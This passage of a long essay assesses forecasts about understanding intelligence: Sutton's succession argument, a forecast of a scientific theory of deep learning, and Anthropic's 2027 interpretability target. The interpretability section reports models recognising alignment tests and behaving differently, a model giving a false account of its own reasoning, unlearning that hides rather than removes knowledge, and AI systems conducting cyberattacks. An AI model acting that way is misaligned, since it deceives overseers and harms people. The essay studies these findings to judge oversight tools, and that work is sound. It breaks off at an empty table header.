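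The 2025 version also implies that the yearly chance will fall after 2030, from 5.6% to 4%, even though computing will be cheaper than ever. In 2022 Sutton said the chances would go up dramatically with every year after 2030. In 2025 he was probably repeating a familiar pair of round numbers without working out what they now implied.

The 2026 figures make more sense, since the yearly chance rises again after 2030. They may also be a substantial retreat. Meeting the 2015 definition requires understanding intelligence as well as building it, so it can't have a 25% chance by 2030 if understanding alone has only a 10% chance. This doesn't follow if "at a deep level" means more than Sutton required in 2015. The remark was also published in Chinese, so translation may have changed the wording and perhaps the number. But a lower figure fits his other comments that week. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*,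 reports him saying that he couldn't yet implement OaK and that human-level AI might take five, ten or even twenty years.

### "Eventually" in the argument for succession

Sutton gave no date at all for the theory when he told Patel in 2025 why he thinks AI will succeed humanity. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation represents all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
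2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable, and said that all four steps "seem clear and sure to happen". Patel agreed with all of them. But in 2015 Sutton had given only a 90% chance that people would ever reach the second step, and a conclusion can't be more certain than a step it depends on. If each step had a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening would be about 66%.

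The second step has some support. Brains exist and work by physical processes, many capable people want to know how they work, and there is no deadline. Sutton also compares understanding intelligence to discovering evolution, the structure of DNA and nuclear fission, all of which once seemed far beyond reach. But he chose those examples knowing they had succeeded. And if Minsky was right that no single principle explains the mind, there may be no point at which researchers have figured it out.

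Sutton's own big world hypothesis raises a further difficulty, since it implies that no mind can hold a complete model of another equally complex one. He can answer that people need to understand only the principles, as a biologist can understand evolution without knowing the history of every beetle. That answer seems right, but it means the step would bring less understanding than the phrase "how intelligence works" suggests.

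The Algorithmic Bridge's *no ai winter on sight* calls Sutton's optimism in a September 2022 post more wishful thinking than scientific prediction. It is also unclear which researchers will come to understand intelligence. If anyone is close, the article's author would bet on cognitive scientists rather than AI researchers.

The argument doesn't need the second step as Sutton states it. Steps three and four require machines that are more capable than people, whether or not anyone understands them. The conclusion would follow just as well if step two were "somebody will eventually build machines as capable as people". That step would also be easier to defend, because a theory is only one of the ways to build them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes another in *On being wrong about AI*, where he says that larger neural networks kept producing better abilities, although researchers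 still don't understand deep learning well enough to predict which abilities will emerge at which scale.

Understanding matters more for what Sutton says about succession afterwards. He wants people to be proud of it as the start of an age in which intelligent beings are designed rather than merely copied. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), the abstract of a later talk, again presents AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". If the successors are trained networks that nobody can explain, succession could still happen, but it wouldn't be the age of design he describes. Patel raised a related worry, that people would very quickly hand power to "entities we don't fully understand".

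### How to judge the forecast in 2030

If machines can do all the intellectual work people do at the end of 2030, but researchers have no agreed theory of why, the forecast event will have happened under the 2022 and 2025 wording but not under the 2015 definition.

A standard way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.06 if the event didn't happen and 0.56 if it did. A know-nothing guess of 50% scores 0.25 either way. With the same machines in the world, Sutton would therefore beat that guess if the event is interpreted as not having happened, and lose to it if the event is interpreted as having happened.

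If "well enough" in Sutton's definition means only well enough to create our equals, every success at building them counts as understanding, even if the builders tried a thousand designs and kept the one that worked. In defence of this looser reading, the builders would know the architecture and the learning rule, and Sutton himself recommends designing only the general principles. Going by Aaronson's complaint, a fairer test may be whether the builders could have predicted from their principles what the machine would be able to do.

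Sutton might also deny that the machines had matched people. He thinks fluent language is at most a quarter of intelligence, and he wants a mind that keeps learning. An LLM whose weights stay fixed could pass every exam and still fall short of his standard. He could prevent that argument by saying now which tests he would accept.

In this scenario, the event forecast in 2015 should be recorded as not having happened, with a note that the machine was built but the theory wasn't found. This would not refute Sutton, who gave a 75% chance that the event wouldn't happen by 2030. But he would have been wrong to assume that the theory and the machine would arrive together. The one-in-three chance by 2040 that his original figures imply would also no longer be usable, because the machine would already exist and the only open question would be how long a theory takes to follow.

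## A forecast that deep learning will have a scientific theory within a decade

Sutton forecast a theory and a machine together. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues made a forecast about a theory alone, since the machines they want to explain already exist. Its shortest form is the title of their paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The paper has fourteen authors, most of them recent PhDs, and grew out of a week's retreat in the Berkshires, as the two lead authors, Jamie Simon and Daniel Kunin, explain in Imbue's *Learning Mechanics*. (Imbue is an AI company that funded the retreat.)

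The predicted theory is mathematical. Theorists would start with a network's architecture, data, measure of error and learning rule, and calculate how training will go, what the network's internal representations and final weights will be like, and how well it will perform. The theory is called "learning mechanics" after the branch of physics that studies how forces move objects, because training moves a network's weights.

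Simon and colleagues deliberately leave a great deal out of the theory they forecast. They want to predict averages, such as the error over a whole test, rather than the answer to a particular question. They leave the meaning of a network's parts to interpretability, which they call the biology of deep learning, and a model's personality and goals to a kind of psychology.

The paper lists ten open questions and forecasts that a theory can solve them "in the next decade", so by about April 2036. In the interview, Simon said he expected today's separate pockets of understanding to join into something like a comprehensive theory "in the next decade or so", but he gave no probability. The paper also makes a weaker forecast, that there will be major progress on these questions in the coming years.

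Five kinds of evidence support the forecast: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, networks that become simpler to describe as they grow very large, regularities in measurements of training, rules for choosing a network's settings, and similarities between networks trained in different ways.

### Solvable networks and infinite ones

In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by some weights and adds up the results. Nobody would use one in practice, because a single layer can compute everything that many such layers can. But the layers do change how the network learns. Suppose the network has two weights, one after the other, and has to make their product $u$ equal to a target $s$. If the weights start out equal and training takes very small steps, the product grows at the rate

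$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

A single weight would grow at the rate $s-u$ and get halfway to its target in about 0.7 units of time, whether the target was 4 or 1. With two weights and a starting product of 0.001, getting halfway takes about 1.0 units for the target of 4 and 3.5 for the target of 1. The network therefore learns the stronger pattern first. Andrew Saxe and two co-authors solved the general case in 2014. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, which may partly explain why they perform well on new examples.

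Very large networks can be easier to describe than small ones, just as a lungful of air is easier to describe than a hundred particles in a box. Theorists let the number of units in each layer grow towards infinity and describe the units as a population instead of one by one.

Theorists have found that a very wide network can learn in two ways, depending on how its output is scaled. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 units had to imitate a network of three units. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its units grew and turned towards the directions of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the units hardly moved, although the error still fell. Theorists call the first kind of learning "rich" and the second "lazy". Lazy networks are much easier to analyse, but they don't develop new internal features, which most useful networks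 need to do.

### The edge of stability

Training moves a network's weights downhill on its error, and somebody has to decide how large the steps should be. For a single weight $x$ with error $\tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$, where $a$ is the curvature, the slope is $ax$. With a step size of $\eta$, one step gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta a x_t = (1-\eta a)\,x_t$$

Every step multiplies the distance from the best value, zero, by $1-\eta a$. The distance shrinks only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires a curvature below $2/\eta$. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use a curvature of 20 as an example. A step size of 0.09 then gives a multiplier of −0.8, so the distance shrinks, while 0.11 gives −1.2, so it grows.

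| Step size | Start | After 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.64 | −0.51 | 0.01 |
| 0.11 | 1 | −1.2 | 1.44 | −1.73 | 38.3 |

In both rows the weight jumps across the valley at every step, and in the second row it lands higher each time.

A real network has many weights, and its error curves more in some directions than in others. The largest of these curvatures is called the sharpness. Classical theory gives no reason to expect useful training once the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, which might suggest that successful training stays safely below that limit.

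Cohen and colleagues found that it doesn't. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 small photographs, with a step size of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The sharpness rose to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as in the table, and after about 215 steps the error jumped. But the error then went on falling, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at about 200. In another run, they reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the sharpness immediately began rising again until it reached the new limit of 300. They saw the same pattern across many architectures and tasks.

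Engineers can't practically avoid this by taking smaller steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image network with almost infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a step size under 0.0009, which would make training far too slow.

A small example shows why the swings don't grow for ever. Suppose the curvature is a second weight, $y$, so that the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}yx^2$. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. If $y$ is 21, the swings in $x$ grow by 10% a step. But each step also lowers $y$ by $0.05x^2$, which is negligible while $x$ is small. Once $x$ reaches 5, a single step lowers $y$ from 21 to 19.75, which is below the limit, and the swings start to shrink. Alex Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that a similar effect holds the sharpness near $2/\eta$ in more general cases. *Understanding Optimization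 in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) derived an equation for the smooth path left after averaging out the swings. The equation accurately predicts the long-run path of real networks, although the calculation is feasible only for small networks and small datasets.

This is the paper's best example of what a theory of deep learning might be like, because researchers measured something surprising, found the reason and then made predictions they could check. But two large gaps remain. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks, and Simon described his own ideas about it to Imbue as hunches. The result also holds only when every training step uses the whole dataset. Engineers almost always use small random batches, and then the sharpness doesn't settle at $2/\eta$.

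### Tuning a small network to set up a large one

The step size is one of a network's hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. They can try dozens of values on a small network, but doing so on the largest models would be far too expensive, and the best values for a small network often work badly on a large one. In one test in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), widening a simple image network from 256 units to 8,192 changed the best step size by roughly a factor of ten.

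A very simple network shows what goes wrong. It passes the number 1 to $n$ units. Unit $i$ multiplies it by a weight $u_i$, typically about 1 in size, then by a second weight $v_i$, and the network adds up the results. One training step changes each $v_i$ by $\theta u_i$, where $\theta$ depends on the error and the step size. This changes the output by

$$\theta\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_n^2) \approx \theta n$$

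If $\theta$ is 0.01, the output of a network with 100 units changes by about 1, but the output of a network with 10,000 units changes by about 100. This happens because the changes made by training all push the output the same way and add up, whereas the positive and negative contributions of the random starting weights largely cancel. Dividing the step size for the $v$ weights by $n$ fixes the problem, so that the output changes by about $\theta$ at any width.

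Other layers need different corrections. Dividing every step size by the width would prevent the explosion, but very wide networks would then become lazy. Greg Yang and Edward Hu devised rules, called the maximal update parametrisation or μP, that let every layer change as much as possible without exploding. An engineer can set up the large network by these rules, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings to the large one.

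"Tensor Programs V" describes two large tests. In the first, BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, beat its published results using settings tuned on a network with 13 million. In the second, a model with 6.7 billion weights used settings tuned on one with 40 million, and it beat the published results for the version of GPT-3 of the same size. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model. Simon told Imbue that engineers used the method a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it is now part of how people think about scaling up. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls μP a notable achievement of modern theory.

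The theory behind it is still incomplete. μP keeps the size of each layer's changes stable as the network gets wider. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that this alone doesn't imply that the best step size stays the same, and that a general proof is still an open problem. According to *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026), the theorist Soufiane Hayou has proved it for deep linear networks when each step uses all the data. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about whether settings carry over when a network gets deeper, not just wider.

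Practice also keeps changing. Muon, a newer learning rule, adjusts a whole table of weights together instead of each weight separately. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (November 2026) explains that work based on μP does not directly cover such rules. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) deals with a newer architecture. So theorists are extending the method quite quickly, but they have to do it case by case, whereas a finished theory ought to cover a new learning rule as soon as somebody invents it.

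### Scaling laws

A network's error on new data falls as engineers give it more weights, data and computation. Over a wide range, the part of the error that more resources can remove follows a power law. If the exponent for size is 0.1, a network ten times as large has $10^{-0.1}$, or about 79%, of that error, and one a hundred times as large has 63%. AI companies can therefore train a series of small models, draw a line through the results and estimate how good a very expensive model will be before they pay for it.

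The fitted line doesn't explain why the error falls this way or why the exponent is 0.1 and not 0.2. Similarly, Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them with gravity. Newton's theory also applied to comets and cannonballs, which were not part of Kepler's laws. Someone with only a fitted line can't be sure how it will change with a new kind of data, or where it will stop being accurate.

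*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, August 2026) showed that the standard scaling formulas are systematically wrong when a model has very little or very much data for its size. The formulas assume that size and data affect the model's error independently. Adding an exponent that links the two reduced the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) offers another formula, which extrapolates better than competing ones. Both are useful for planning training runs, but they describe the scaling curve without explaining why it has that shape.

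The usual explanation of the power law is that the data already contain one. A few words are very common and a huge number are rare. If the $k$th most common fact comes up with a frequency proportional to $1/k^{1.1}$, and a model of size $N$ stores only the $N$ most common facts, the remaining facts come up with a total frequency proportional to roughly $N^{-0.1}$. The error then follows a power law with an exponent of 0.1. If the frequencies fell as $1/k^{1.2}$, the exponent would be 0.2.

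Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, did a calculation of this kind for a toy language model that predicts each word from the one before, and their curves closely matched experiments on real text. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that general features of the models, such as the way they turn scores into probabilities, fix the exponents, and that the details of the data mostly affect how high the curve starts. Researchers could test the two accounts by training the same network on datasets with very different word frequencies. If the exponents hardly changed, that would be evidence against the usual explanation.

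### Different networks, similar representations

The fifth kind of evidence is that networks trained differently often end up alike, so one theory might cover many of them. Image generators turn random noise into pictures, and generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more like those of models trained on images.

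Representations are much harder to compare than pictures. One way is to look at which things each network represents as close together. If a language model and an image model both place an apple close to a pear and far from a truck, they partly agree. But closeness can be measured in many ways, and Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure. Kunin warned in the interview that different things can look alike when each consists of thousands of numbers. The similar pictures are therefore stronger evidence than the similar representations, because anyone can check the pictures by looking.

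### Objections from inside and outside

Simon and colleagues reply to several objections, including that AI will understand itself before people do and, more directly, that capable researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They answer the second objection by saying that many of the phenomena to be explained appeared only in the last few years, that physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have since joined the field, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. These points are reasonable, but the slow growth of other sciences is a better reason to expect a theory some day than to expect one by 2036.

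They largely accept the objection that LLMs are too complex. They expect building up to a theory of LLMs to take considerable time, and in the meantime they hope for "local theories" of particular parts, such as the rules for step sizes. So they could answer most of their ten questions by 2036 and still have no theory of an LLM as a whole.

Others say that researchers need a theory of data. A network can memorise photographs with randomly assigned labels, but it can't then label new ones correctly, because there is no pattern to learn. With the true labels, the same network does well on new photographs, so the difference must come from the data. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of deep learning and a theory of data are both necessary, and that one of their ten questions is about data. In *Thoughts on Learning Mechanics*, a sympathetic post, a researcher in the field admits to not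 having found a satisfying theory of data yet.

The most thorough outside criticism is *Quick Paper Review*, which appeared on an AI safety forum shortly after the paper. The reviewer thinks Simon and colleagues argue more convincingly that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer argues that most of the work so far has explained things engineers already knew. μP is the notable exception, but researchers could also have found its rules by experiment or from toy models. The example with $n$ units above suggests that part of μP needs very little theory. But theorists had worked out the mathematics of infinitely wide networks before anyone used it to tune a language model.

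A commenter replied that such sophisticated theory explains little about the best LLMs, and that this is a sign the important complexity is in the data. The reviewer answered that a learner's own tendencies matter too, because a rock can't generalise however much data it gets. The reviewer also asked why an adequate explanation should exist at all. Simon and colleagues can't answer that until they have one.

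The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics isn't a theory of all of deep learning, because it offers no hope of understanding the procedure that a particular network has learned. If a hospital wanted to know why its model recommended the wrong drug for one patient, even a perfect learning mechanics might reveal only how often the model makes mistakes. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but the title of their paper implies a broader theory.

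### How to score the forecast in 2036

None of the ten questions has a resolution criterion. The table lists suggested criteria for four of them. The exact numbers are debatable, but it is better to debate them before 2036.

| Open question | What would count as an answer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can theorists predict scaling exponents in advance? | For five new datasets, they predict the exponent to within 10% before anyone trains a network on them | Derivations for toy models, and rival explanations |
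| Can they understand and eliminate all hyperparameters? | They calculate settings that come within 1% of the error found by a full search, or prove that some settings can't be eliminated | Engineers still search, but on a small network |
| How does sharpness depend on the architecture and affect what a network learns? | They calculate the rise in sharpness for a realistic network trained on random batches, and predict its effect on new examples | Proofs of the rise for deep linear networks |
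| In what sense do different networks learn similar representations? | Researchers agree on a measure and use it to predict which new pairs of networks will be similar | Different measures give different answers |

The exponents would make the best test. "Thoughts on Learning Mechanics" points out that an exponent is a single number that depends on the data, the architecture and the training method, so theorists are unlikely to predict it correctly without understanding how the three interact. A prediction within 10% would also be accurate enough to be useful. If the true exponent is 0.1, a network a thousand times as large has 50% of the original removable error, and a forecaster whose exponent is off by up to 10% would predict between 47% and 54%.

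The question about representations will be the hardest to score. Simon told Imbue that the answer is probably yes for some version of the question and no for another, and that the real problem is defining "similar". Researchers could solve that problem by agreeing on a definition without discovering anything, so the criteria in the table also include predictions.

The forecast's chance of success also depends on how many of the ten questions must be solved. If each has an 80% chance of being solved by 2036, independently of the others, theorists have only an 11% chance of solving all ten but an 88% chance of solving at least seven. Simon and colleagues probably didn't mean that a single failure would refute them, so seven seems a fairer standard, though they haven't named one.

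### Would it be a theory of intelligence?

Simon and colleagues hope that the principles of learning in artificial networks will also help explain biological intelligence. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat, and the theory those engines inspired explained much more than engines. Aeroplanes also led to a better understanding of how birds fly. But the same aerodynamics applies to birds and aeroplanes, whereas nobody has shown that brains learn by anything close to the rule that trains artificial networks. A theory of that rule might therefore not apply to brains.

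Learning mechanics could do well on the tests of prediction and design, and it has already made a start on both. It would explain more about learning than about intelligence. The edge of stability appears even in a network that can only sort small photographs, and the mathematics does not identify the point at which a network becomes intelligent. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, so he could still regard a theory of why some networks learn from fewer examples as a large part of a theory of intelligence. On McCarthy's definition, a theory also has to explain the computation that a trained network uses to achieve a goal, which is outside the scope of learning mechanics.

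Simon and colleagues compare their physics, biology and psychology of deep learning to Marr's three levels. This places learning mechanics at the bottom level, physical implementation, while Marr thought the top level mattered most. The comparison may understate what learning mechanics could explain, because a theory of why networks prefer simple patterns would also help explain what they compute. A full explanation would still require a theory of the patterns themselves. For language models, those patterns come from what people write, so theorists would have to explain a good deal about human thought before they could fully explain what such a model learns.

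## Forecasts that trained networks would be understood by 2027 or 2028

Even a complete learning mechanics would not explain what a particular trained network contains. Interpretability researchers study that question, and the deadlines in their field are much nearer. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, gave 2027 as the company's target for being able to detect most problems in a model by looking inside it.

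### Features and circuits

When an LLM processes text, each of its units, or neurons, takes on a number called its activity. Researchers first hoped to match each neuron with one concept. That sometimes worked in image networks, where they found a neuron that detects cars and responds to wheels in the lower part of a picture. In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things.

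The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents a concept with a combination of neurons. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. But a cat on a chair and a cat eating bread would both make all three neurons fire, so the scheme works only if few concepts are active at once.

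Real activities are graded. If "cat" adds 0.8 to the first neuron and 0.35 to the third, a text that is twice as much about cats might add 1.6 and 0.7. The amounts double but their ratio stays the same, so the concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activities. Researchers call such a direction a feature. To find features, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list of activities $x$ as a sum:

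$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

The directions $d_i$ are the same for every text. The numbers $f_i$ give the strength of each feature in this text, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero. A person or another AI then reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and names the feature. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. When its researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

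A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they affect one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In its best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas.

1. The words of the question activate features for "Dallas" and "capital".
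2. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, although the word "Texas" is nowhere in the question.
3. "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin", and the model gives that answer.

The researchers then replaced the "Texas" activity with activity for California, and the model's output was "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the middle step helps produce the answer.

### A target for 2027 and a bet on the 2030s

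Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He described this as a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power.

The two events seem nearly the same. The company was aiming to have by 2027 roughly what its head would bet on for 2030 at the earliest. A manager may have good reasons to set a target earlier than his median forecast, and the 2027 date is best read as a target of that kind. The company's head was in a hurry because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

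He was optimistic partly because recent work had moved quickly. A year earlier, nobody could trace a model's steps or identify millions of its concepts. He also described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

### What AI researchers expected for 2028

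Researchers outside Anthropic had been less hopeful. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 912 of the respondents whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. The median answer was "unlikely", defined as a 10–40% chance, and only 20% thought it more likely than not.

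An example from Lindsey and colleagues illustrates the question. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1. The network had not done this, but schools teach addition that way, and the training text presumably explains it that way too.

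The respondents' record on other questions is poor. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and it took about three. But underestimating what AI would be able to do doesn't show that they also underestimated how well people would understand it.

### Progress since the essay

Confidence in features was already fading when Amodei wrote. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature labelled "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Lie detectors built from features generally did no better than simpler methods. Researchers also didn't agree on what the parts of a network are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai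 and colleagues, 2025) lists how to divide up a network as one of the field's unsolved problems.

Newer methods rely less on a complete list of parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in ordinary English and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, though it never wrote this.

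The training rewards a description only for being useful to the second copy, whether or not it is true, and the second copy could in principle learn a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts are present partway through a model's processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably.

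In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its evidence for superposition and that most neurons are interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's estimates for the open model Qwen3-32B in *I Can See Everything*. Counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of these sides had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

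He gives the example of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. He thinks neurons pick up new triggers from old ones, as when a detector for "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Some people at OpenAI called this a historic moment, several interpretability researchers thought it was fine, and Mowshowitz's view was in between. Even *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay that took the claim seriously and expressed hope that it was right, called the field "very far from being solved".

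Part of the difficulty is that labelling each neuron doesn't explain what the neurons do together. If a computation runs through ten neurons, and researchers have an independent 90% chance of understanding each, they have only about a 35% chance of understanding all ten. Cammarata would reply that the chances aren't independent, because every neuron he understands narrows down what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword. That may be true, but researchers would still have to work out the remaining neurons.

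*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether single neurons are useful in practice. Single neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped auditors find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. In another test, they helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a test of the model's answers alone could easily miss.

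### Full explanation or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up this goal in favor of "pragmatic interpretability". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from a safety problem, using whatever method works, and measuring progress on tasks with a clear result.

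Their motivating example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, an unexpected result. Either the model was very well behaved or it recognised the tests. The researchers found directions in its internal activity associated with being tested and weakened them, and the model then misbehaved in some of the tests. They learned something important about the model without explaining most of what goes on inside it.

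Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had also replied to Amodei's essay with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but now doubted it. One reason for the doubt is that if a model contains a billion concepts and researchers have found 30 million, to use Amodei's own figures, they can't rule out a tendency to deceive somewhere in the other 97%.

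The best argument for the ambitious side is that major discoveries rarely start from a list of practical problems. Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be good for. Cammarata adds that "deception" may not be a single thing in a network, so a researcher who looks only for deception could miss the smaller mechanisms that produce it.

Anthropic has also moved in the pragmatic direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Another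 is that Claude and other systems have done things nobody wanted, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know why.

This change probably improves the chances of meeting the 2027 target, which was about detecting problems. But it makes a full explanation of any large model less likely in the next few years, because fewer people are working on one.

### Whether the target will be met, and how anyone would tell

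Anthropic has under a month left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or until the end of December 2027 on a more generous reading. Even with the extra year, it will probably miss the target as Amodei worded it. Interpretability already finds some important problems that other methods overlook, but it is far from reliably finding most of them. The amount of forensic work Lindsey describes also suggests this, since a reliable detector would have caught more of these problems before the models did any harm.

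"Most" is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that no one can test a model in every situation. It also reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one would expect them to behave better when they know somebody is checking. So researchers who score a scan against test results can't be sure those results are right.

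Planting flaws in models would solve part of this problem. One team could hide flaws in fifty models, leave another fifty unchanged, and ask outsiders to identify the flawed models and what is wrong with them. Half the outsiders should work without interpretability tools, because otherwise the tools may get credit for flaws that anyone could have found by talking to the model. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the scan should also have to flag, before a model's release, most of the serious problems that users report over the following year.

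False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose a scan checks a model for 1,000 possible problems, and the model has 20 of them. If the scan finds 16 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it raises 65 alarms, and about three-quarters of them are false. Amodei adds the easily broken condition that developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the scan's results, because the model may simply learn to pass the scan.

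Outsiders are beginning to get the necessary access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its models, and that Goodfire will study the models' internals. But OpenAI and Goodfire had discussed an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, so Goodfire isn't an ideal judge.

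The sceptical majority in the survey looks likely to be right about 2028. The survey asked whether ordinary users would be able to know a system's true reasons because the system explains them correctly, and silent reasoning makes that harder. Developers can now sometimes discover a model's true reasons, but this takes special tools and a lot of work.

### One network and intelligence in general

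Amodei notes that people understand snowflakes and economies in principle but not in detail. If researchers explained everything in Qwen3-32B, they could understand that network in detail without knowing the general principles. Their explanation would not by itself show why networks develop the structures they do, or how a different network works.

The explanation would also be enormous. At one line per concept and 40 lines to a page, labels for a billion concepts would fill 25 million pages, without describing how the concepts interact. Engineers could search this catalogue for the cause of a particular mistake, which would be very valuable. But if a theory has to be shorter than what it explains, the catalogue would hardly count as one.

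Much of the catalogue would be about the world rather than intelligence. If Dallas were in Oklahoma, a network trained on text from that world would have a different circuit and answer "Oklahoma City", but it would be just as intelligent. A theory would have to describe what the two networks share, such as the ability to retrieve one fact and use it to find another, and explain how training produces it.

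Researchers could work towards that by comparing many networks. Cammarata's idea about offshoots is a start, because it is meant to apply to both image and language models. But a pattern found in every trained network might come from the way engineers train them. Nobody knows, either, whether a person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas arrives at Austin through steps like Claude's.

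## How the forecasts compare, and what a long search says about the date

The table lists fifteen dated forecasts in the order they were made. Fourteen come from forecasters discussed so far. Muehlhauser quotes the other, by the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978.

| Who | Made in | What was to happen | Deadline | Theory or machine | Outcome |
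|---|---|---|---|---|---|
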